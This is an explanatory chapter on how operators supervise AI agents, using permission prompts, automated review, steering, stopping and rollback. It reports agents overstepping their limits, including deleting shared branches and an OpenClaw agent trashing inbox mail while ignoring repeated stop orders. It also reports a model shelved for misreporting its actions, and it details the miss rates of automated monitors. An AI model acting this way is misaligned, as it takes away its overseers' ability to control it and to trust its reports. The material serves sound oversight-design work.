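More elaborate editing tools don't necessarily lead to better plans. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 13 people at an industry research lab repaired plans drawn as diagrams of connected steps. In the basic version, participants could edit single steps or have a model rewrite the whole plan. The advanced version added tools for rewriting a selected part and for merging or splitting steps. Plans made with the basic tools were slightly better, contrary to what the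 researchers expected. Participants checked less as they tired, and late in a session they accepted plausible results without verifying them.

In a separate test without people, He, Kim and colleagues gave a model broken plans and instructions for fixing them. On arithmetic problems, the plans led to the correct answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote them in full, and about 55% of the time when it saw and rewrote only the affected part. However, full rewrites also changed some steps that should have stayed the same, on average up to 3% of them, depending on the type of fix. An operator who asks for a full rewrite should therefore compare the old plan with the new one.

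Whether the billing engineer should review the plan depends on how likely the review is to catch the error. Suppose, for illustration, that a review takes ten minutes, one plan in four contains a serious error, and an error found after step 3 takes five hours longer to fix than one found in the plan. Before subtracting the review time, an engineer who spots every error saves an average of 75 minutes per plan. One who spots one in eight, roughly the success rate in the currency task, saves about nine minutes, so skipping the review would work out about the same. The engineer can improve the chance of catching an error by asking the agent to list its assumptions about the data. Comparing row counts before step 3 would also catch the missing invoices if the review didn't.

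## Does asking the operator to approve each action work?

Even with a good plan, the agent still has to choose hundreds of tool calls. Many harnesses therefore add permission prompts, which require the operator to approve or refuse an action before it runs. During the billing migration, the engineer might see one prompt for running the agent's copying script and another for deleting the MySQL database.

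### How a permission prompt works

When the model requests a tool call that needs approval, the harness holds the call until the operator answers. In Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the approval prompt for running a project's tests contains a short description, the command and up to four options. The operator can approve the command once, approve it and stop further prompts for commands that begin the same way, switch to automatic review, or refuse. If the operator adds a comment to a refusal, the agent receives it as the reason and keeps working. A refusal without a comment ends the turn.

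According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in Claude Code's Manual mode the agent needs the operator's approval for most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). It can read the project's files without approval.

The harness enforces the pause for approval, so it holds even if the model ignores its instructions. An instruction in a prompt or a standing instruction file can't guarantee a pause. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites the case of a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

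An approval prompt gives the operator a chance to catch an agent that does more than they wanted or misjudges what an action will affect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, adapts several examples from the company's incident log. One user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. Neither deletion command is unusual in itself, so the reviewer has to compare it with what the user meant.

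Most approval prompts give little help with that comparison. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed research and commercial systems and found that production prompts mostly show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it permits everything in the script.

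### "Don't ask again"

Frequent prompts also tempt operators to give permanent approval. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". If an operator chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves an allow rule, and matching commands then run without a prompt in that code repository, including in all future sessions.

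Operators can also write allow rules themselves, using an asterisk to stand for any text. The rule `git log *` lets the agent view a project's history, while `git *` allows every command in the version-control program git, including some that discard unsaved work. Rules for programs that run scripts are even broader. If the billing engineer gets tired of approving trial copies and allows every command that begins with `python`, the agent can run any Python script it writes, including one that deletes the old database, without prompting the engineer.

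Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule, which lets specified shell commands run without approval. It says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow programs that run scripts, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts entirely.

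*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, the user had let actions through automatically. Some users had turned off the prompts to avoid hundreds per session.

People who keep permission prompts on don't always read them. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. If respondents overstated how carefully they read, the true share of careful readers is lower.

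### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but a much smaller share of plans. They may be clicking without reading, or most of the requests may be harmless. If 97% were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. To learn whether people notice the dangerous requests, someone has to plant one that they should refuse.

Anthropic published such an experiment in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

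Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the operator. This automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check alone caught 800 and people alone caught 6. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
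| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, people and the check would have stopped 943 commands, so human review raises the share stopped by about 0.6 percentage points over the check alone. It adds so little partly because people were especially poor at spotting the commands that the check missed. They caught 6 of those 116 commands, but would have caught about 16 if their errors were unrelated to the check's. The commands that got past the check may have looked harmless to people too.

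Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's rate stayed level. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the switch, and testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

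The company was testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in customers letting agents run longer. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad command. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A developer whose own work is at risk may read commands more closely.

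Ordinary work also rarely contains one obviously dangerous command among routine ones. The billing agent does its damage with a script that looks reasonable but skips some rows. A planted command should be easier for both people and the check to spot, so the experiment could overstate how well they would do in practice.

Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, so the manually approved sessions may have offered more opportunities for serious harm.

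### Tests outside Anthropic

People did better in two smaller independent experiments, though neither repeated Anthropic's design. In the first, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, often in a way the request itself didn't show. In one example, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

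Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
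| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, since the interval around the adjusted difference runs from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. At these speeds, an operator would also need about 28 minutes to answer fifty of the fullest prompts, compared with 14 minutes for fifty short ones. The extra time would be hard to justify for routine commands but easy to justify for deleting a database.

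Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. But reviewing was their only task, they made just 12 decisions, and every second request was unsafe. A programmer has other work to do and, after approving fifty harmless commands, expects the next one to be harmless too.

Yan studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. In a second group, a model approved eight actions and referred ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven. People who saw ten prompts instead of 18 were therefore no better at blocking the actions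 that went too far, although 18 prompts may be too few to cause fatigue.

A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Of their 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". An "ask" rule protects operators only if they are prepared to say no, and when the prompts came, this group approved two thirds of the actions that went too far. After adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less than the group asked to approve every action, yet participants in all three groups reported high control. Not every approval was a mistake, since some people may have been happy to let the assistant add $12 travel insurance.

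Critics have focused on what automated checks still miss. Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. According to Yan, it missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority.

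### Automatic review by default

Auto mode began as an optional preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer alternative for developers who skipped all permission checks so they could start a large task and walk away. In August 2026, after the experiment, it became the default for new sessions on most of Claude Code's paid plans for individuals and teams. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend this default to most of its other Claude apps.

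As Anthropic described the system in March, some actions skip the automated check. The harness lets the agent read files, and also edit files inside the project, because the user can review those edits through version control. It also applies narrow allow rules, but suspends broad ones, such as a rule that permits any Python command, while auto mode is on. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the check.

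The check reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. A quick first pass flags suspicious-looking actions, and a slower second pass reasons about those. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second pass reduced this to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous actions through. Among 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two passes together could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%, and Anthropic has changed the check since then. Even so, a check that catches more dangerous actions will also interrupt more harmless work.

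When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The check has a list of actions it should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service, and operators can add to that list.

Operators get far fewer prompts after the change. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* claims that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

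### Vigilance and the "Ironies of Automation"

Psychologists studied similar lapses of attention long before AI agents existed. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Lisanne Bainbridge drew on this research in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial process control. She observed that designers automate a job because a machine does it better than a person, then ask the person to make sure the machine is working properly. Yet even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for long when almost nothing happens.

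The fall from 17% to 5% fits this pattern, though answering prompts differs a little from watching a dial because the operator has to respond every time. The answer is almost always the same, so it becomes automatic. Researchers who study security warnings call this habituation, and Salerno and colleagues see a similar effect in their interviews. If they are right, telling operators to concentrate harder won't help much while the harmless prompts keep coming.

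Bainbridge noticed another irony that applies to auto mode. Automation leaves people with the tasks that designers couldn't automate, which are often the hardest, and deprives people of the practice and current knowledge those tasks require. Suppose the check blocks the billing agent three times in a row, an hour into the migration. Claude Code then asks an engineer who hasn't been following the work to judge the blocked actions. To judge them well, the engineer first has to find out what state the two databases are in.

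### What approval is still good for

An operator's approval is most valuable when the decision depends on something only the operator knows. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated an earlier remark as consent. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history, though only the user knew whether they meant that.

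The check also doesn't receive the results of tool calls. In the migration, it wouldn't receive PostgreSQL's error messages about the rejected invoices, and it has no information that the company needs those invoices. The engineer knows the company needs them, but would have to see the errors or the row counts alongside the prompt to notice that any were rejected.

Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes oneself may still be sound even though its own testers caught so little, because they were answering a stream of routine prompts. People would probably do better with a few requests that they knew to be important, though neither Anthropic's study nor the two smaller ones tested this.

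Some systems already require approval for only a few kinds of action. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a tool for running scientific workflows in which the operator must approve every workflow submission and any change outside the user's workflow and data folders. The agent can edit files inside those folders without approval. Changes elsewhere in the user's home folder always need approval because the agent could otherwise alter its own permission settings.

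Claude Code's users can do something similar with ask rules, which trigger an approval prompt even in auto mode. The billing engineer could add one for the command that switches the live service to PostgreSQL and another for the command that deletes the MySQL database. The engineer would compare the row counts before approving either command.

However, ask rules match the text of a command, so the agent could delete the database another way without triggering one. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. For the migration, the engineer could give the agent a read-only MySQL account, then delete the old database personally after confirming that the new one is complete.

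## How can an operator correct or stop an agent while it is working?

Operators often notice a problem only after an action they approved is under way. Suppose the billing engineer has approved the agent's copying script. Ten seconds after it starts, the harness shows PostgreSQL's first errors about invalid dates, and the engineer wants the agent to keep those invoices with an empty date. How much more goes wrong depends on how the engineer intervenes.

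### Four ways to intervene

An operator can queue a message, which the harness holds until the agent finishes its turn. Steering delivers the message during the turn, without ending it. Interrupting ends the agent's current run but keeps the session, so the agent can start again from a new instruction. Killing the process shuts down the agent's software through the operating system, which works even if neither the model nor the harness responds.

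In its documentation for developers who build on its Copilot coding agent, GitHub recommends queueing messages that add work, such as a request to also fix the tests, and using steering for corrections, such as telling the agent not to create a file. A message waits in the queue unless the developer's software marks it as steering.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can direct through messaging apps, has the opposite default. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, a message sent during a run steers it unless the user has chosen another mode. Another mode interrupts the run and starts again from the newest message. So the same message could have different effects in different products.

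### How steering works

Since a model takes in nothing new during a reply, a steering message has to wait for the next call to it. In OpenClaw, this happens in four steps:

1. The model requests one or more tool calls.
2. OpenClaw runs all of them.
3. OpenClaw adds any waiting messages to the conversation.
4. The model receives the tool results and the messages together.

Copilot works similarly. If the turn ends before Copilot can add the message, it moves the message to the front of the queue for the next turn.

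A correction can therefore arrive too late even if the harmful action hasn't started. If the model requests the copy and the deletion of an old backup in one reply, a correction sent during the copy reaches the model only after OpenClaw has run both. GitHub suggests steering when an agent is about to make a mistake, but this works only if the agent hasn't yet requested the mistaken action.

OpenAI lets developers steer its GPT-6 models, but not earlier ones, by sending a correction while the model is working. According to OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, a correction can cut a long reply short. The service finishes the item in progress, ends the reply there and starts a new one that includes the correction. It doesn't cancel tools that have already started or undo earlier actions. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* release notes (2026) announce that its users can now correct GPT-6 Astra in this way.

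When OpenAI's service confirms that it has accepted a correction, the correction has only been queued. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the engineer has presented something and is still waiting for evidence that the agent has understood it. The agent's next action is better evidence than the confirmation.

A correction sent as a separate message while a permission prompt is open also stays in the queue, and the model won't receive it until the engineer answers the prompt. It is safer to refuse the action first.

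Queued corrections can also disappear if the connection between the harness and OpenAI drops, because they exist only on that connection. The harness then has to check which corrections the model received before resending any, so OpenAI advises developers to keep their own record.

### A correction ten seconds into a forty-second call

Suppose the script takes forty seconds to process 40,000 invoices, saving each batch permanently and skipping invoices with invalid dates. If nobody intervenes, the agent will then spend another twenty minutes rewriting queries, running tests and switching the live service to PostgreSQL. The engineer intervenes ten seconds after the script starts.

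| Operation | What happens to the script | When the model receives the correction | State of the work at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | It runs to the end | After about twenty minutes, when the turn ends | The live service is running without the skipped invoices |
| Steer | It runs to the end | At second 40, with the script's result | Every valid invoice is in PostgreSQL, and nothing depends on the copy yet |
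| Interrupt | It stops if the harness also ends the commands it started; otherwise it runs to the end | Soon after second 10, at the start of a new run | The script has processed about 10,000 invoices, or is still running |
| Kill the process | It usually stops | Only when the engineer restarts the agent and sends the correction again | The script has processed about 10,000 invoices, and no agent is running to tidy up |

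Steering is probably the best choice here. Letting the script run for thirty more seconds does no harm, and afterwards only the invoices with invalid dates are missing. The agent can then change the date column and copy those. If the operator interrupts instead, the agent first has to find out where the script stopped, or it may copy some invoices twice.

If the running command is deleting the old database, the company could lose its records within thirty seconds, so the engineer should interrupt or kill the process. The deletion may still continue, because a database server can keep running a command after the program that sent it has ended.

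Long tool calls are also the most likely to delay a correction. Suppose an agent makes nine calls of one second each and one of forty seconds. A correction sent at a random moment has an 82% chance of arriving during the long call. The average wait for corrections sent at random moments is about 16 seconds, although the average call lasts less than five. The engineer can shorten the wait by asking the agent to split the copy into ten calls of four seconds. Ignoring the time between calls, a correction sent 10 seconds into the copy would then reach the model two seconds later.

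### Does the agent change course?

An agent can receive a correction and still fail to apply it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 165 web tasks involving a forum, a code-hosting site, an online shop, a shop's administration pages and a map. The researchers rewrote each task so that the first request left out a detail, contained a mistake or included an unwanted restriction. A later message added the detail, corrected the mistake or withdrew the restriction. Together, the request and the message always amounted to the original task, so the researchers could check the result automatically. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the requests and messages, and the researchers reviewed them.

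For each task, the researchers first ran the agent on the flawed request alone. They then replayed that run, inserted the message 60% of the way through and let the agent continue. An agent that had taken ten actions in the first run would receive the message after the sixth. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed as the user finally intended, calculated from the paper's counts.

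| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |

Even the best model failed on almost half of the tasks. Some of these failures may have little to do with the interruption. The runs used for comparison never received the correction, so they don't show how many tasks the agents would have completed if the user had made the right request at the start. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

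The messages did help. Without them, Opus completed only 2% of the revision tasks and 13% of the addition tasks as intended. It completed 30% of the retraction tasks, which is surprising because every message was meant to be essential. Perhaps Opus sometimes ignored the unwanted restriction from the start.

When agents failed, they typically kept working from outdated assumptions. In one task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user added that the trip should start at Randyland, another place in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the field and recalculated the routes before answering.

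The billing agent could make the same kind of mistake if it replied that it would keep the invoices but still required a value in the date column. The engineer should check the column or count the invoices with empty dates before trusting the reply.

Most agents that recovered did so within about ten actions of the message, after which success rates levelled off. On tasks of this length, an operator who sees no change after ten actions might as well interrupt.

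Another experiment spread the missing information over three messages. Opus completed 42% of the tasks after receiving all three, compared with 52% to 55% when one message was enough. The timing of the messages may explain part of the gap, but the gap is still a reason to send known corrections together. GitHub warns that several steering messages in quick succession can make the agent's work worse, and suggests ending the turn and starting over if the direction changes a lot.

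Zou and colleagues also suggest that later messages can interfere with earlier ones, because DeepSeek's success rate fell from 21.2% to 20.6% between the second message and the third. That is a difference of one task out of 165.

### The OpenClaw inbox case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, couldn't stop an OpenClaw agent that was working on her email. This is the inbox case that Yan cites. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) collected on his blog, she had asked the agent to suggest messages to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says the agent lost her instruction during it.

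Her screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, and in the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. One carried the comment "Nuclear option" and was meant to trash every message from before 15 February that wasn't on the agent's list of messages to keep.

Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent that it hadn't stopped until she killed all the processes on that machine. The agent apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again.

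Most of this rests on Yue's own account. The screenshot supports the order of the messages and commands, but it was Yue who attributed the problem to compaction. Accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails, while an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* says it deleted hundreds.

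It also isn't clear why the stop messages failed. The harness may have held them until the run ended, or the model may have received them and kept working. Faster delivery would have helped only if the harness was holding them.

Soon afterwards, OpenClaw added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that end a run, according to release notes for a test version (OpenClaw, 2026). Yue had used both phrases, but she doesn't appear in the notes, so the connection is an inference. A phrase ends the run only if it is the entire message, so "stop the copy after the March invoices" doesn't end it. But Yue's other message, "Stop don't do anything", might not end it either. A stop button would avoid this problem.

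### Limits that don't depend on the model's memory

Yue's instruction to wait was only text, which compaction could remove and the model could ignore. The same is true of a steering message. According to OpenClaw, steering doesn't change which tools a run may use. Even if the billing engineer steers with "don't touch the old database", the agent still has an account that can delete it.

Limits are therefore safer in the harness, or in the systems the agent uses, than in the conversation, because they don't depend on the model remembering them. An email agent could work through an account that can read and label messages but can't delete them. Yue did want to delete some messages eventually. For that, the agent could list the messages it suggests deleting, and an ordinary program could then delete only those she ticked.

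A stop command should likewise go to software that can end the run without relying on the model. It also has to work from whatever device the operator has at hand, which in Yue's case was a phone. Some autonomous products don't document a stop command at all.

Ending the process may not end the task. In the release described in OpenClaw's notes, some interrupted tasks resume after a restart. This is useful after a power cut but dangerous if the operator killed the process to stop the task. A harness with this feature needs to record whether a run crashed or someone stopped it deliberately. The operator should also withdraw the agent's access before restarting it.

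### Checkpoints and rollback

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. To reverse that work, the operator needs a checkpoint, which is a copy of the state saved at a particular moment. Restoring that copy is called rollback.

A checkpoint may cover only part of what has changed. A coding agent edits the project's files, adds to the conversation, and may run commands that affect other systems. If the engineer restores the files from an hour ago but keeps the conversation, the model's context will describe edits that no longer exist, and the agent may act on stale assumptions, as some agents did in Zou and colleagues' test. If the engineer restores only the conversation, the agent may repeat edits that are already in the files.

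For small pieces of work, databases have their own form of rollback called a transaction, which groups changes so that the database keeps either all of them or none. If the copying script ran as a single transaction, interrupting it at second 10 would leave the new tables empty, with no partial copy to sort out. But a failure at second 39 would also discard everything.

The latest checkpoint may already contain the error. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint every ten minutes, the agent makes a mistake at minute 12, and the engineer notices at minute 45. The last clean checkpoint is from minute 10, so rolling back loses 35 minutes of work, including the parts that were correct. If the harness keeps only its newest checkpoint, the engineer can restore only the one from minute 40, which already contains the error.

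How much rollback can achieve depends on the action:

| Action | What the engineer can do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Edit the service's code | Restore the earlier version, if the harness or the engineer saved it |
| Copy invoices into PostgreSQL | Empty the new tables and start again, until the live service begins writing to them |
| Switch the live service to PostgreSQL | Switch back, then transfer the invoices created since the switch |
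| Delete the MySQL database | Restore a backup, if there is one |
| Charge a customer's card | Issue a refund, though the customer may already have been short of money |
| Email wrong balances to customers | Send a correction, but the first email stays in their inboxes |

An action becomes hard to undo when its effects reach people or systems outside the operator's control. Developers can sometimes substitute a reversible action, such as moving email to the trash instead of permanently deleting it. Gmail keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, so Yue could have recovered hers if her agent only trashed them.

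In a shared system, rollback can also undo other people's work. If the engineer restores this morning's copy of the billing database, any invoices that colleagues issued in the afternoon will disappear.

The harness should save checkpoints automatically before risky actions, because a model that doesn't detect the risk won't request one. The harness should also store them where the agent's account can't alter or delete them.

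### Keeping a correction for the next run

Neither a promise like the one Yue's agent made nor an operator's correction has any effect on the next session unless the software saves it.

*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser interface for agents that people normally control through a terminal. The agent submits a draft email, plan or code change, and the user can approve it, edit it or ask for part of it to be rewritten. If the user gives a reason for an edit or deletion, AgentClick records the reason in a file called MEMORY.md, which the agent uses in later runs. Users can also add guidance to a step in the agent's trace for it to follow on similar tasks.

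In one demonstration, the user found a reply too formal and asked for a lighter style with emoji. The agent used that style for the next email without a reminder. It was still connected to the same review, so the example is weak evidence that corrections carry over to a new session.

AgentClick also lets users review and edit the compaction summary before it is saved. If Yue's diagnosis is right, she could have restored the missing instruction at that point, provided she had noticed it was gone.

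Zhuang and colleagues present three walkthroughs but no user study. They don't measure whether saved corrections prevent repeated mistakes or whether people read the summaries carefully.

An operator who explains the reason for a correction helps the agent judge where else it applies. During a data migration, the instruction "Keep invoices with invalid dates" is useful only where such invoices exist. "Ask before dropping any customer record, because the accounts have to balance" would also help with the next migration. A broader rule against deleting any record could prevent the agent from clearing its own test data.

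A memory file works only if the model follows it, so it suits preferences better than hard limits. AgentClick's review step also relies on written instructions, in this case about when the agent should submit its work. This lets it work with existing agents without changes to their code, but an agent that ignored the instructions could presumably skip the review.

No interface can make a model keep to its instructions. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the model's planned October release because the model tended to exceed its authorised tasks and misreported its actions in some tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the new model similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely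 to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work.

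## When should an agent stop and ask?

An operator can correct an agent only after noticing a problem, and the agent often encounters it first. Suppose an agent is migrating billing records to PostgreSQL, which rejects the invoices with invalid dates. The agent can decide what to do with them or ask the engineer. It will sometimes guess wrong if it never asks, but asking about everything would save the engineer little or no work.

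### Mixed initiative

Interface researchers call a design "mixed-initiative" when either the person or the software can take the lead. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats the question of when the software should take the lead as a decision under uncertainty. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that read a user's email and offered to make calendar entries. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

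The value of each option depends on what the user wants. The numbers in this table are illustrative, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| LookOut's choice | The user wants an appointment | The user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the appointment | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

Horvitz's method weights each value by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. If there is a 60% chance that the user wants an appointment, filling it in is worth 0.60, doing nothing 0.64 and asking 0.82, so LookOut should ask. With these values, asking is best when the chance is between 37.5% and 87.5%. LookOut should do nothing below that range and fill in the appointment above it.

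The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted action does more harm to someone concentrating on another task, so the software should require stronger evidence before it acts. Someone in a hurry loses more when the software doesn't help, so it can act on weaker evidence. LookOut's users could change the values or set the thresholds directly.

If the user ignored a question, LookOut displayed an apology and disappeared. An agent halfway through a migration needs a safer default, such as setting the rejected invoices aside until somebody answers.

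### A rule for asking

An agent that already has a task can rarely do nothing, so it usually has to choose between asking and going on. Let p be the chance that it has misread the request, L the cost of acting on the misreading, and c the cost of the question. Going on costs p × L on average, and asking costs c. The agent should therefore ask when

p × L > c

Suppose a misreading would lead to 30 minutes of rework and asking a question takes two minutes. If the chance of a misreading is 20%, going ahead without asking adds six minutes of rework on average, so the agent should ask. If the chance is 5%, the average drops to a minute and a half, so the agent should go ahead. The break-even point is a chance of one in fifteen, or about 6.7%.

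This rule assumes that the answer settles the matter. If the engineer doesn't know the answer or misunderstands the question, the agent has used the two minutes and still runs the risk. When only some answers settle the matter, the expected saving shrinks in proportion to the share that do. At p = 0.2, asking breaks even when one answer in three settles the matter.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version that doesn't need this assumption. The agent lists the possible meanings of a request, gives each a probability and considers the possible answers to a candidate question. For each answer, it works out the best action and how good the result would be. The value of the question is the average improvement over acting immediately, and the agent asks the question when that value outweighs the burden of asking. A question has no value if every possible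 answer would lead to the same action, however uncertain the agent is.

A common alternative is to ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold. But the break-even point is c divided by L, so a threshold that suits one task will be wrong for another with higher stakes. Dong and colleagues compared the methods on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the method had an advantage over a live agent because the researchers had already assigned a value to each outcome and a penalty to each question.

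### How the stakes change during the work

The longer an agent works from a misreading, the more work it wastes in total, but the less of that waste a question can prevent. Suppose the billing agent has 30 minutes of work that depends on leaving out the invalid invoices. After 20 minutes, if the assumption is wrong, those 20 minutes are lost whether the agent asks or not. A question can save only the remaining ten. When the agent decides whether to ask, L is the loss that an answer can still prevent.

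L rises sharply when the next action is hard to undo. The table assumes that every question takes two minutes, and its repair times are invented.

| When the agent could ask | Loss an answer could still prevent | Ask if the chance of a misreading exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 30 minutes | 6.7% |
| After 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 20% |
| Before switching the live service | 5 hours | 0.7% |
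| Before deleting the only copy of the old records | 1,000 hours | 0.003% |

The first two rows assume that the agent will consider asking again before the switch. If it won't, L should include the five hours from the start.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer depends on when an agent receives it during a run. They gave agents 84 task variants with information missing and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. The agents couldn't ask for the information themselves, so their skill at asking didn't affect the results. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

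On short tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents solved 80% when they had clarification from the start and 78% when they got it 10% of the way through. This fell to 50% at the 30% mark and 39% at the 70% mark, about the same as with no clarification (40%). Clarification about which data to use lost its value more gradually.

The paper's detailed results are mixed, although its abstract claims that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. On the tool-use tasks, agents solved 25% when they got a very late answer about data and 33% when they got none. On code repairs with an unclear goal, however, they solved 71% when the answer came at the 90% mark and 46% without it. Many of these figures rest on fewer than 30 combinations of task and model.

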